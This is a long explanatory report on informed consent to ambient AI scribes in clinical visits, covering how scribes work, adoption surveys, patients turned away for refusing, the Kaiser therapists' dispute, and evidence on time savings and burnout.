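# Patient and Clinician Consent to Ambient AI Scribes When Use Is Mandatory

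## How ambient scribes work and what consent requires

An ambient scribe is software that records a clinical conversation and uses AI to draft the visit note for the patient's medical record. Health systems buy it mainly to save clinicians time. Notes take up much of a clinician's day and often part of the evening, and a doctor who types during a visit spends much of it looking at a screen. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports that time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment in a pilot with 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system.

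An ambient scribe must capture a private medical conversation to work. Clinicians have long been ethically required to get a patient's agreement before operating or examining. People disagree about how far that requirement applies to a note-taking tool, especially when a clinic tells patients to accept the recording or go elsewhere, or tells its doctors to switch the tool on.

### How widely clinicians use them

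Estimates of ambient scribe use depend on what a survey counts. In the United States, Doximity, a professional network for physicians, found that 29% of physicians used voice documentation tools such as ambient scribes between November 2025 and January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar 28% for January and early February 2026, but that includes any AI that documents billing codes, charts or visit notes. Adoption appears much higher among hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the country's largest medical-record system, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. The study counted every hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or begun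 to, so the figure measures availability, not how likely a patient is to encounter a scribe at an appointment.

Two Australian estimates of AI scribe use among GPs differ, and The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) attributes the gap to how the questions were worded. Wisbey (2025), in *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported a poll by the news service of the general practitioners' college in which use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Six months later, a survey of 1,535 GPs found 18.7% using one. The college asked about scribes "in your general practice", which could include a colleague's, while the later survey was about GPs' own consultations. More than a third of GPs who use a scribe run it in at least 80% of consultations.

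Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to. Barts Charity, a London health charity, reported a newer survey in which about four in ten were using a scribe and a further 23% had tried one and stopped. Blease and colleagues recruited volunteers through a doctors' website, so the difference between the two results is a poor measure of growth, but use has almost certainly increased.

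### One visit, from microphone to signature

In an invented visit, Ruth Pell, 58, sees her family doctor because her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. Her son sits in. The doctor asks whether she minds an AI scribe helping with the notes, she says that's fine, and the doctor puts a phone on the desk. Mrs Pell presses a hand below her breastbone to show where it hurts. The doctor asks whether she has any pain down the arm, and she shakes her head. The son mentions that his uncle, her brother, had a heart attack at 52. She says she takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril for her blood pressure, then finds the box in her bag and corrects the dose to 20. She has slept badly since her husband started drinking again. The doctor feels her ankles and finds no swelling but doesn't say so, then orders a heart tracing.

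The scribe then performs a chain of conversions. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that each stage works only on the previous stage's output, never on the visit itself, so information lost early is usually not recovered.

The phone's microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. The microphone misses anything silent, such as the hand on the chest, the shaken head and the look of the ankles. Kuhn therefore advises clinicians to speak their findings aloud, though one doctor in the Pennsylvania pilot found this awkward in front of patients. Some products save a recording at this point and others process the sound as it arrives. Either way, the data soon leave the room. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey,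 says she records on her personal phone, but the app uploads the conversation straight to a cloud service built to comply with HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, and the phone keeps no copy. A software company that Mrs Pell may never have heard of then holds her words.

Speech recognition software then converts the numbers into text. Several sentences may fit the same stretch of sound, especially when people interrupt each other or speak with an accent that was rare in the training data, and the software picks the most likely one. Gordon warns that scribes sometimes confuse "I do" with "I do not", a small error that could be serious in a visit about chest pain. The risk of error also varies between patients. Kuhn cites research on home health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients, although that research tested only the recognition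 software, not a complete scribe.

Next, the software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each group as doctor, patient or someone else. If a label is wrong, the doctor's question about arm pain can appear in the transcript as Mrs Pell's own complaint. She answered by shaking her head, so there would be no spoken "no" to contradict it. The same kind of error could attribute her brother's heart attack to her.

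A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a note. It generates the text piece by piece, adding likely continuations based on the transcript, the formatting instructions and patterns learned from a great deal of other text. In condensing the visit, the model may drop the bad sleep or keep the 10 milligrams that Mrs Pell corrected. It may also add what such notes usually contain. If the draft lists clear lungs when nobody listened to her lungs, that is a fabrication, a statement that nothing in the visit supports. The unmentioned ankles are an omission, something clinically relevant that was part of the visit but is missing from the note. Kuhn thinks omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page draws attention to them. The husband's drinking raises a different problem. If the model keeps it, his wife's record will describe his drinking even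 though he was not in the room and agreed to nothing.

The result is the draft note, the scribe's text before a clinician has reviewed and signed it. In the Pennsylvania pilot, it usually arrived in less than a minute. Copies may now be stored by the scribe's vendor as well as in the clinic's record system. One company can supply both the scribe and the record system. For example, *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes a scribe that Epic has built into its own record software.

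The doctor's review is the only step at which someone who was in the room reads the text. By then the doctor may have seen six more patients, and has to remember that Mrs Pell shook her head. The draft reads fluently and has no obvious errors. Rob Hosking, who chairs the Australian GPs' college's technology committee, told Wisbey that doctors in a hurry are tempted to just import the draft, and that they don't easily recall notes they didn't write. The review is important because tests on simulated visits have found errors in many drafts. Once the doctor signs, the draft becomes the medical record and the doctor is responsible for everything in it, including any arm pain it wrongly records.

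Most systems delete the audio recording after a set period, according to Gordon. Any recordings, transcripts, drafts and technical logs that a vendor or health system keeps are outside the medical record, and Kuhn points out that they can resurface in a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. Deleting the recording quickly leaves less of the patient's data to leak, but it also destroys the best evidence that Mrs Pell never complained of pain in her arm.

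### Dictation and human scribes

One GP told Blease and colleagues that she does not ask patients about her scribe because she never asked them about her Dictaphone. With both tools, a doctor signs a note that a machine helped to type, but the notes are produced differently. A doctor who dictates has already decided what matters and speaks the note in finished sentences, usually after the patient has left. Only the doctor's voice is recorded. Dictation software can mishear, but unlike an ambient scribe, it does not have to tell speakers apart or compose a summary, and the doctor checks the text against words they have just spoken.

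A human scribe is closer to an ambient scribe, because another party hears the whole conversation and writes the note. But a person in the room can see a patient shake their head and can ask the doctor questions. The patient can also see the scribe and ask for a few minutes alone. A human scribe normally leaves no recording. Some patients will still prefer a phone on the desk to a stranger in the room, and the human is not always the more private option. In a review of more than 198,000 emergency visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, human scribes cut the median time a physician spent on documentation by about 3.3 minutes per note compared with no scribe, while AI scribes produced longer notes.

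### The elements of informed consent

Medical ethicists usually divide informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and authorization. The clinician tells the person what matters to the decision, and the person understands it, chooses without coercion or undue pressure, and gives permission. The person must also have the capacity to decide. Someone else has to decide for a small child or a patient with advanced dementia.

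Disclosure seems to be the weakest part of consent in everyday practice. Kuhn writes that patients may reasonably want to know whether the clinic keeps audio or transcripts, who can see them, whether anyone uses them to train or improve software, and whether patients can decline without harm to their care. Mrs Pell heard that an AI scribe would help with the notes, which is close to the example question in KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* That explanation covers the tool's purpose but none of Kuhn's points.

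Patients can misunderstand what they are agreeing to even after full disclosure. "Taking notes" suggests a transcript, so a patient could easily agree without realizing that a language model will write the note and may get it wrong. The reader whose letter prompted Gordon's column said yes when her doctor asked, but later felt "a little freaked out." Her regret suggests that a quick yes at the start of an appointment is weak evidence of understanding, though it doesn't prove that she misunderstood anything.

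Whether consent is voluntary depends on what happens if the patient refuses. If the doctor simply types the notes instead, as KFF Health News says will usually happen, Mrs Pell has a choice. If the receptionist tells her to find another practice, even an excellent leaflet does not make her consent voluntary. She may also feel much milder pressure to agree, because she needs help with her heart from the same person who is asking for her consent.

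Authorization can be opt-in, where nothing is recorded until the person agrees, or opt-out, where recording goes ahead unless the person objects. Mrs Pell opted in, but nobody asked her son, whom the phone also recorded. In the Pennsylvania pilot, clinicians confirmed consent with everyone present before they started recording. One GP in the survey by Blease and colleagues relied on notices on the doors and desks of the consulting rooms, which treats silence as permission whether or not the patient has read the notice. In the same survey, 63% of scribe users said they routinely sought consent.

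Recording also strains the usual model of consent in a way that surgery does not, because patients agree before they know what they will say. Mrs Pell's husband's drinking came up ten minutes after she agreed. A patient can ask the doctor to pause the scribe before discussing something sensitive, but only if she sees the subject coming and knows that pausing is possible.

### Four permissions inside one question

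Her single yes has to cover a good deal. Megan Prictor, who studies health technology at Melbourne Law School, takes the question apart in the University of Melbourne's *Patients should be told when doctors use AI to listen in*. Patients, she argues, consent to the listening, to the collection of sensitive health information and possibly to an algorithm's processing of it, and Australian law treats these separately. For a scribe in general, it helps to distinguish four things a person may be asked to accept:

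1. Recording: a device captures the voices in the room.
2. AI drafting: a model composes the note that enters the record.
3. Vendor storage: a company keeps audio, transcripts or drafts, for a period that differs between products.
4. Secondary use: someone uses the recording or the note for a purpose other than this patient's care, such as training AI.

People can reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. A patient might be happy for software to write the note but object to a company keeping her voice. Another might not mind storage but distrust the drafting because she once found a stranger's diagnosis in her file. How far a clinic can honour these preferences depends partly on how the software is built. An ambient scribe must capture speech to draft a note, so a patient cannot accept drafting and refuse recording. Long storage is a design choice, since some products process speech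 without saving a recording. Secondary use is the easiest to separate, because Mrs Pell's note would be the same if nobody trained a model on it. It is also the one patients are least likely to hear about. Darius Tahir, a reporter at KFF Health News, says that companies may use data from an appointment to improve their software without telling the patient, and that US rules are considerably looser once the company has removed identifying information.

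### Mandates, and the clinician's side of the microphone

A scribe can be mandatory formally or in practice. A formal mandate is a written rule that clinicians must use the scribe, or that patients must accept it to receive care. A practical mandate exists where refusal is allowed on paper but has such serious consequences that few can refuse. Suppose Mrs Pell has a tight chest, and her clinic tells her she is free to decline the scribe but that the next appointment with a doctor who types is in seven weeks. No rule forces her to accept, but she will say yes. A clinic can therefore follow a flawless opt-in procedure and still impose a practical mandate. A clinic that relies on a poster gives patients more real choice than the poster suggests if anyone who objects can easily see a doctor who types.

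Doctors can face either kind. A health system might let them write their own notes but set appointment lengths on the assumption that the scribe saves time. Gordon, who likes her scribe, worries that corporate health systems will press doctors to use the saved time to see more patients.

The clinician's consent matters too, because the microphone also records her half of the visit. The recording can reveal a question she forgot to ask or a guess she made aloud before changing her mind. The software then writes in her name, and a vendor may store her speech or put it to secondary use, as it may with the patient's. In the Pennsylvania pilot, patients consented aloud, while the project treated clinicians' answers to the baseline survey as implied consent to take part. Department leaders had nominated some of those clinicians. Implied consent was probably harmless in a small pilot that set out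 to recruit interested clinicians, but it would be a much weaker basis for a rule covering a whole workforce.

An employer can ordinarily require doctors to use new software, such as a billing screen, without their consent. It is less clear that this should extend to a device that captures everything a doctor says to patients. Of the physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association, 85% said they want to be consulted about, or responsible for, the adoption of AI in their practice.

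## How scribes become hard to refuse

Most clinicians who use ambient scribes adopted them willingly. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), a review by a US institute that evaluates health technology, reports that clinicians have taken up scribes more enthusiastically than any other recent technology, though no regulation required them to. Some clinicians would still rather write their own notes, and some patients would rather not have software listen to their appointments. What happens to them depends on the clinician's employer or the patient's practice.

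### Patients told to accept the scribe or leave

In 2025 Kobi Leins, an Australian expert in AI governance, booked her child an appointment with a medical specialist and declined the practice's request to use an AI scribe. She had reviewed that product in her work and did not want it to process her child's data. The practice replied by email that the specialist required the technology and that Leins was welcome to look for someone else (Williams, 2025, *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere*). The appointment did not go ahead, and she got her deposit back.

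The practice explained that because of the specialist's "high workload and limited time", it was now "unable to perform timely assessments without the use of AI transcribing tools". So the specialist had come to rely on the scribe to get through the day's appointments, and a family that declined it would need time the practice said it no longer had. Williams saw the email, which makes this the best documented of the known cases.

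A similar case came to light in Melbourne in May 2026. A psychiatrist used a form that directed new patients who declined AI transcription to another provider. The clinic that hosts the psychiatrist issued a statement that differed from the form, so the rule may have been the psychiatrist's own. *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026), by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, also attributes the refusals to the psychiatrist. The group says the case is not isolated, but the figures it then gives are for how many GPs use scribes, not how many turn patients away. It does quote a patient who had no chance to refuse a scribe and called the experience part of a "forced inevitability".

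*Stop AI being forced on patients in medical settings*, an anonymous Irish petition on the campaigning website Uplift, describes harsher treatment, though on weaker evidence. The petitioner went to a hospital consultant for the results of cancer tests and learned that AI was recording the appointment. The petitioner objected several times, was told that the AI was for notes and letters, and stayed because the results mattered more. Leins at least kept her child's voice off the recording. When the petitioner asked on social media whether this had happened to others, many said it had, and some said that doctors had refused to treat their children unless they agreed to the recording. All of this testimony is unverified, and the part about children is second-hand. The petition gathered 1,000 signatures within a week in August 2026, which shows that many people dislike the idea of forced recording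 but not how many have experienced it.

The Australian cases show that some clinics turn patients away for refusing a scribe, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

### Why "go elsewhere" can be an empty offer

Australia's health practitioner regulator told Williams that patients have no obligation to see any particular practitioner and can leave at any time, just as a practitioner can generally decline a patient outside an emergency. (The section on the law covers whether a practice may lawfully decline a patient over a scribe.) Parting is harder on the patient than on a busy specialist, because the specialist can fill the gap from the waiting list and the patient has to join another one.

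Patients often see a specialist through a GP referral, so changing specialists can mean another GP visit and another fee, followed by a new wait. That wait can last months for psychiatry or a child's assessment. Some care is also unavailable elsewhere on the day of the appointment. The Irish petitioner's consultant had the test results, and no other doctor could have explained them that day.

Insurance can also close off alternatives. Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit health organization based in California, insures its members and employs or contracts with the clinicians who treat them. A member who goes outside that network for therapy may have to pay for it. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* describes a settlement, reached with the US Department of Labor in early 2026, under which Kaiser will pay at least $28 million to members who had paid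 for mental health care outside the network. The department had alleged that Kaiser failed to maintain an adequate network. In 2023 California's regulator fined Kaiser $50 million over long waits for appointments and other problems. Kaiser blamed a surge in demand during the pandemic and a strike by its therapists, and says it now meets the state's requirements, but its therapists disagree. At a San Francisco hearing in July 2026, covered in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, they described distraught patients who could not get an appointment with a human for weeks. Having to search for a second therapist would be a serious burden for a patient in that position.

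A patient who refuses a scribe can probably still find a GP who will type, if they live in a city with a choice of GPs. The spread of scribes does not by itself remove that option, because the patient only needs a doctor who is willing to switch the scribe off. Leins saw a danger that turning away patients who refuse would become the industry's normal position.

Refusing can also be awkward for patients who can say no and still be seen. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, was at her own medical appointment there when her doctor told her, without asking, that the scribe would be on. She thought for a moment and refused, and the doctor stopped the recording. But the doctor seemed uncomfortable with her afterwards, she recalled in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, and she later changed doctors. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser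 social worker in Oakland, thinks patients find it hard to refuse largely because of guilt. They often hear that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so refusing feels like taking that away from their doctor.

### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser announced in 2024 that it was rolling out a scribe made by the start-up Abridge across more than 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Vincent Staupe, a Kaiser spokesperson, told Proof News that use is optional for both clinicians and patients. Some therapists have chosen not to use it. Jess Metzinger, a social worker in Walnut Creek, does not think saving five minutes is worth the risk of a data breach. Marcucci-Morris doesn't use the scribe either, and says she keeps up without it.

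Marcucci-Morris told American Community Media, in an interview used in The Markup's article, that Kaiser has required therapists to see more patients in recent years, leaving them barely enough time between patients to eat or use the toilet. She says managers can treat therapists who don't keep up as failing to do their jobs, and may discipline them. As a union steward, she accompanies colleagues during investigations into late notes and unmanageable caseloads. She says management frequently recommends Abridge in those cases as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She calls this coercive because therapists must either use the software or risk losing their jobs.

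If she is right, this is a nearly pure example of a practical mandate, since no manager orders the therapist to use the scribe and the recorded offence is late paperwork. But the public evidence is thin and comes mainly from one steward, who sits on the union's bargaining committee during a contract fight and whose role puts her in touch with colleagues who are in trouble. Lisa Whelan, who works in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that the drafts are "pretty darn good", though she wants the recordings destroyed once she has finished a note. However, Kaiser has not publicly rebutted the claim about discipline. Its statement to American Community Media covered patient consent, storage and time saved, and Staupe did not answer Proof News's questions about labour concerns.

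Recommending a time-saving tool to someone who is behind on notes can also be ordinary good management. Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group in Ohio, deliberately invited doctors who struggled to finish their charts into its scribe pilot, and most said they would try anything that might help. Kaiser therapists hear much the same suggestion, but according to Marcucci-Morris, their jobs may depend on how they answer.

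The therapists' position also affects patients, because Kaiser relies on therapists to ask for consent. Several told American Community Media that they cannot explain how Abridge handles recordings because Kaiser won't tell them. When one of Pacheco's coworkers raised concerns, a supervisor replied that it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work. Kaiser told the outlet that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and records nobody without their knowledge and consent.

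In March 2026, about 2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals in Northern California went on strike for a day, alongside more than 23,000 nurses. Scribes were a small part of the dispute. AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* reports that the National Union of Healthcare Workers mainly fears Kaiser will replace therapists with AI, which Kaiser denies. The union wants the contract to limit new technology to assisting employees, a term its members in Southern California won in 2024. Its complaint about time is more relevant to scribes. Emma Olsen, a psychiatrist and union steward, told AP that management wants to cut the time therapists spend on notes and messages so that they can see patients back to back.

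The old contract expired on 30 September 2025. In June 2026, after 34 bargaining sessions, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that talks were at a standstill and that the union had rejected its proposal for a joint committee on AI. The committee, which would have included clinicians and union representatives, could have given input and made recommendations, but the union wanted a binding limit. The offer was still open in August, when Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) announced four days of mediation starting on the 11th and repeated an offer of raises totalling 17.5% over four years. By early September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). No settlement seems to have been announced since.

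Kaiser said in its August message that its proposal would keep time for documentation and other work between visits, but with "an updated definition". That definition may affect scribe use more than the AI committee does. The scribe stays optional if therapists have enough time to write their own notes, but a therapist who has only enough time to check a draft will need it, regardless of the contract's terms on AI.

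### Two rollouts that left use optional

Cleveland Clinic began its full rollout of an AI scribe in March 2025. According to the clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking*, clinicians did not have to use the scribe, and within 15 weeks more than 4,000 of the 6,000 eligible clinicians were actively using it. Patients had to agree aloud before a clinician recorded them. Eric Boose, the doctor who led the pilot, said the tool is not for everyone because some clinicians already have good templates and a team that helps with the notes.

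A later paper, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), was written by employees of the clinic and of the scribe's maker, Ambience Healthcare. It reports that of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended training and 4,826 used the scribe at least once. About 1,300, a little over a fifth, never used it, and the paper mentions no penalty for them.

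The clinic did, however, organize the rollout to encourage high use. Its contract with Ambience set milestones for how many clinicians to bring on board in each wave. Department chairs received dashboards of their departments' progress and prewritten messages to send out, and a dedicated group reviewed usage and promoted adoption. A year after the rollout, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits. A doctor in a department that looks slow on its chair's dashboard is still free to decline, but she may have to do so more than once.

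Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee put less pressure on clinicians to use its scribe. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital gave more than 2,400 clinicians access at once on 15 January 2025. It encouraged training without requiring it, did not ask clinicians to see more patients in return, and did not aim for everyone to use the tool. By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had tried it, and about a fifth of visit notes included text from the scribe.

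Some clinicians did not use the scribe because they had no iPhone or iPad, had no time to set it up, or were happy with how they already worked. Others did not want AI in their notes. Concern about recording, from either the patient or the clinician, was one reason people used the scribe only partly or stopped using it. About half of the people with access had not used it after ten weeks, so refusing it probably had little consequence for them. Ten weeks is early, though, and the hospital surveyed only people who had used the scribe, so nobody asked the rest whether they felt any pressure.

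No health system appears to have published a rule that its clinicians must use a scribe. Some have usage targets, but the known ones apply to whole organizations. Cleveland Clinic had its contract milestones. At Stanford Health Care in California, 48% of clinicians had adopted the scribe by a stage when executives had expected 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Executives could easily pass the pressure to meet such a figure to department chairs, who could pass it to doctors, but no quota for individual doctors is known. The known written rules apply to patients and come from single practices, like the Melbourne psychiatrist's form. The documented cases among clinicians involve scribes that are mandatory in practice or, quite often, fears that they will be.

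Employers still have a financial reason to press clinicians to use scribes. Merlino and colleagues note that some of a scribe's benefits grow with the share of visits in which clinicians use it. A hospital that has bought licences for everyone also pays for the ones that go unused when clinicians refuse. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) evaluated a pilot in England's National Health Service in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. They advise against buying licences for all users at the start and prefer gradual, opt-in deployment to large mandated rollouts.

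### From optional to unavoidable

A scribe can become unavoidable without anyone deciding that it should, most directly through the appointment schedule. Wright and colleagues point out that other institutions have sometimes given clinicians a scribe on condition that they see more patients per session. A doctor can turn down that offer more easily than a schedule change that applies to everyone.

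Cleveland Clinic found that its scribe saves users an average of 14 minutes a day. Suppose a clinic with the same result adds one short appointment to every doctor's list. A doctor who uses the scribe still goes home at about the usual time. Her colleague who types has an extra patient and an extra note but has saved no time. A third doctor uses the scribe but has complicated patients and saves only five minutes, so he falls behind too. Wright and colleagues warn that wide availability of scribes at their own hospital may change expectations of efficiency for all clinicians, including those who never adopt one. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) objects to productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice, when doctors need some of that time to read the drafts properly.

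So far the effect on schedules looks small. The study described in the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) linked scribe use to 0.49 more visits a week per clinician, or about one extra patient every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that revenue from additional visits was $167 a month for each clinician who adopted a scribe. These averages could hide a few clinics with very heavy schedules, but they do not suggest that hospitals in general have already filled the time scribes save with more visits.

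Leins's specialist seems to have been further along. Once a doctor cannot finish the day's notes without a scribe, she cannot easily offer a patient an appointment without one. Accepting the scribe then becomes a condition of being seen, even if no written rule requires the doctor or the patient to use it. A clinic's promise that patients may opt out therefore means little unless its doctors have time to type their own notes.

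Employers can also remove the alternatives. Vanderbilt covered roughly 40% of the cost of its AI scribe by ending contracts for virtual scribes, who usually listen in remotely, and by relying less on in-person scribes. This saving is sensible if the AI does the job as well, but some Vanderbilt users said that heavy editing reduced or eliminated the time they saved, particularly compared with a good human scribe. Those who want a human scribe back may find that there is no longer a budget for one and that the main alternative to the AI is typing notes themselves. Neither Vanderbilt nor Cleveland Clinic reports dropping dictation software, but it would be an obvious next cut for a hospital that also pays for an AI scribe.

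On a smaller scale, default settings can also make scribes hard to refuse. Epic has made its built-in scribe broadly available to its customers, and PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale* notes that hospitals can activate it without a separate installation. This is convenient for doctors who want a scribe, but if a hospital makes recording the normal start of a visit, a doctor who objects has to switch it off twenty times a day, and a patient who objects has to interrupt the doctor.

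Patients can refuse an AI scribe only if they know it is being used. Digital Rights Watch read the privacy policies of 60 clinics and found that four mentioned AI scribes. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told American Community Media that requests for consent range from a direct question at check-in to a line buried in the intake paperwork.

Finally, scribes can become hard to refuse because clinicians lose the skill of writing notes themselves. Cresswell and colleagues found that vendors sometimes offer clinicians free access, which encourages familiarity and dependency before the employer has chosen a product. Most of the English GPs they studied were already good at writing short, accurate notes during a consultation. One complained that it took five minutes to read what had happened last time, when their own brief notes would have taken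 20 seconds. A hospital doctor described dictating a letter as thinking the case through. Clinicians who leave that work to a scribe for a few years might write more slowly afterwards and find it harder to decide what belongs in a note. The risk is greater for doctors in training, whom Vanderbilt included in its rollout, because they may never build up speed.

This is the most speculative of the routes. Cresswell and colleagues followed users for only a few weeks, and a few of them said that the scribe's summaries did not help them recall a patient as their own notes did. This evidence falls far short of showing that doctors forget how to write notes. Most still get plenty of practice, since only 32% of scribe users in the Mass General Brigham comparison turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits.

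## The view that a scribe is an ordinary documentation aid

Many doctors think of a scribe as another tool for writing notes, like the pen, the Dictaphone and the keyboard. Patients never had to approve any of those. On this view, a doctor might mention the scribe out of courtesy, but a patient has no more right to refuse it than to refuse the keyboard, and a clinic can require staff to use it, as it can with any other software.

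### The dictation analogy

The best-developed version of this view comes from a lawsuit over a recording. In 2026 Gail Raphael, a patient in Washington State, asked a clinic for the audio of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. The American Medical Association and Washington's medical and hospital associations filed a brief against giving patients access to such recordings. The associations asked the court to treat scribes no differently from dictation and handwritten notes, according to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published on the American Medical Association's own news site. In August a judge ruled that Raphael had no right to the audio.

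The associations argue that later doctors rely on the signed note because a doctor has decided what belongs in it and answers for it. Doctors have always used rough material to write the note, such as jottings on a pad or a tape of their own voice, and the associations say that none of this is part of the record. On this view, a scribe's recording and draft are rough material too, so the associations called recordings and transcripts "merely temporary administrative tools". At Raphael's clinic, the doctor treats the draft this way, editing it and adding details the software has left out.

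The case was about who could have the recording afterwards, so the associations didn't need to argue that doctors may record without asking. Others do apply the analogy to consent, like the British GP who never asked patients about her Dictaphone. Clinics don't ask for consent before typing notes or using record software, even though the software may keep a patient's diagnoses on a company's servers. For decades, hospitals also sent dictated tapes containing names and diagnoses to outside typing services. A defender of this view might ask why a patient who can veto the scribe can't veto all of that too. Patients who must sign a form for every piece of office equipment will also soon stop reading the forms, including the ones about surgery.

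### From useful to expected

Some hospital leaders think doctors may one day have to justify not using AI. Dave Newman, chief medical officer for virtual care at Sanford Health, a 56-hospital system based in South Dakota, wonders when not using it will become irresponsible. He says in *Why Sanford Health would have a 'riot'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that he would be very sceptical of an accountant who did his taxes on an abacus, and would feel the same about doctors who don't use AI "if it's the best available tool". Sanford reports that 95% of clinicians feel less mental fatigue with the scribe, and Newman thinks there would be a riot if Sanford took it away.

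The job market may also help make scribes standard. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026), an opinion piece by a data architect at a Texas health system, says hospitals now need to offer the technology just to recruit physicians. Once most new doctors expect a scribe, those who type their own notes may have to justify doing so.

Newman's comparison depends on his condition that AI is the best available tool. An accountant with an abacus is slower and makes more mistakes, both of which harm the client. When a doctor types slowly, the burden falls mostly on her, because she has to finish her notes in the evening. To call her irresponsible, Newman would need evidence that her patients get worse care. Some evidence suggests that patients benefit from scribes, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at them. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reports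 23.5% more direct interaction time during appointments at nine English sites. Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note-taking* describes a small survey in which 47% of 118 patients thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen. More attention is a real benefit, but it is far from proof that a doctor who types is practising badly.

### One way of working for a whole practice

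A clinic that accepts the analogy can also argue that it should be free to choose one way of writing notes, just as it chooses one record system. New staff then learn a single routine, and doctors covering for each other find notes in a familiar form.

Safety is a better reason. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe a trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. They point out that the vendor controls the scribe and can change it without notice, so nobody can guarantee that it works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Their team therefore tracks documentation figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates unexplained shifts. This would be hard if every doctor had picked a different app.

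Standardizing can also save money. As UW Health expanded its AI scribe, the number of its clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A hospital can save on that scale only if most of its clinicians with human scribes switch.

These are good reasons to choose one product and support it properly, but weaker reasons to make everyone use it. Vanderbilt and Cleveland Clinic each offered thousands of clinicians the same scribe and still let them write notes their own way. A clinic can also insist on what colleagues need, such as a standard layout and a deadline for finishing notes, without making clinicians use a scribe.

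### What the studies of benefit found

Any argument for requiring scribes depends partly on how much they help. The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), followed 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe at five US academic health systems and 6,772 who did not. It compared the changes in the two groups' working time, a method called difference-in-differences. Before adjustment, documentation time per eight hours of scheduled appointments fell by about seven minutes among clinicians with access and rose by about seven among the others. After adjustment, the estimated saving was 16 minutes, or 10%.

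Total time in the record system fell less, by 13 minutes (3%). Rotenstein and colleagues suggest clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the record, such as patients' messages and test results. Work outside scheduled hours fell by about three minutes, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The earlier figures of about one extra visit every two weeks and a small rise in revenue also come from this study. None of the five systems made adopters book more patients in return for the scribe. In the raw figures, weekly visits fell by about 1.5 among adopters and 1.8 among the rest, so the "extra" visits mostly reflect a smaller drop among adopters.

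This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as adopters being slower typists, and for changes that affected everyone, such as an update to the record software. It cannot fully account for the effect of choice, because clinicians at four of the five systems opted in, and a doctor who signs up for a scribe may be changing how she writes notes in other ways. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months.

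The best-known burnout result comes from a study with a weaker design. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge's scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, though that analysis included only 186 clinicians, partly because one system had left out the burnout question.

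That is a large drop for one month, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the drop the scribe caused. The clinicians were volunteers, and about 40% of those who enrolled did not complete both surveys. The answers were not anonymous, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may have wanted to please the managers who recruited them. Abridge distributed the survey for five of the six systems and one of its employees was a co-author, although the two researchers who analysed the data took no money from the company. The result is good evidence that volunteers who stayed with the scribe felt better, but poor evidence of how a typical clinician would fare.

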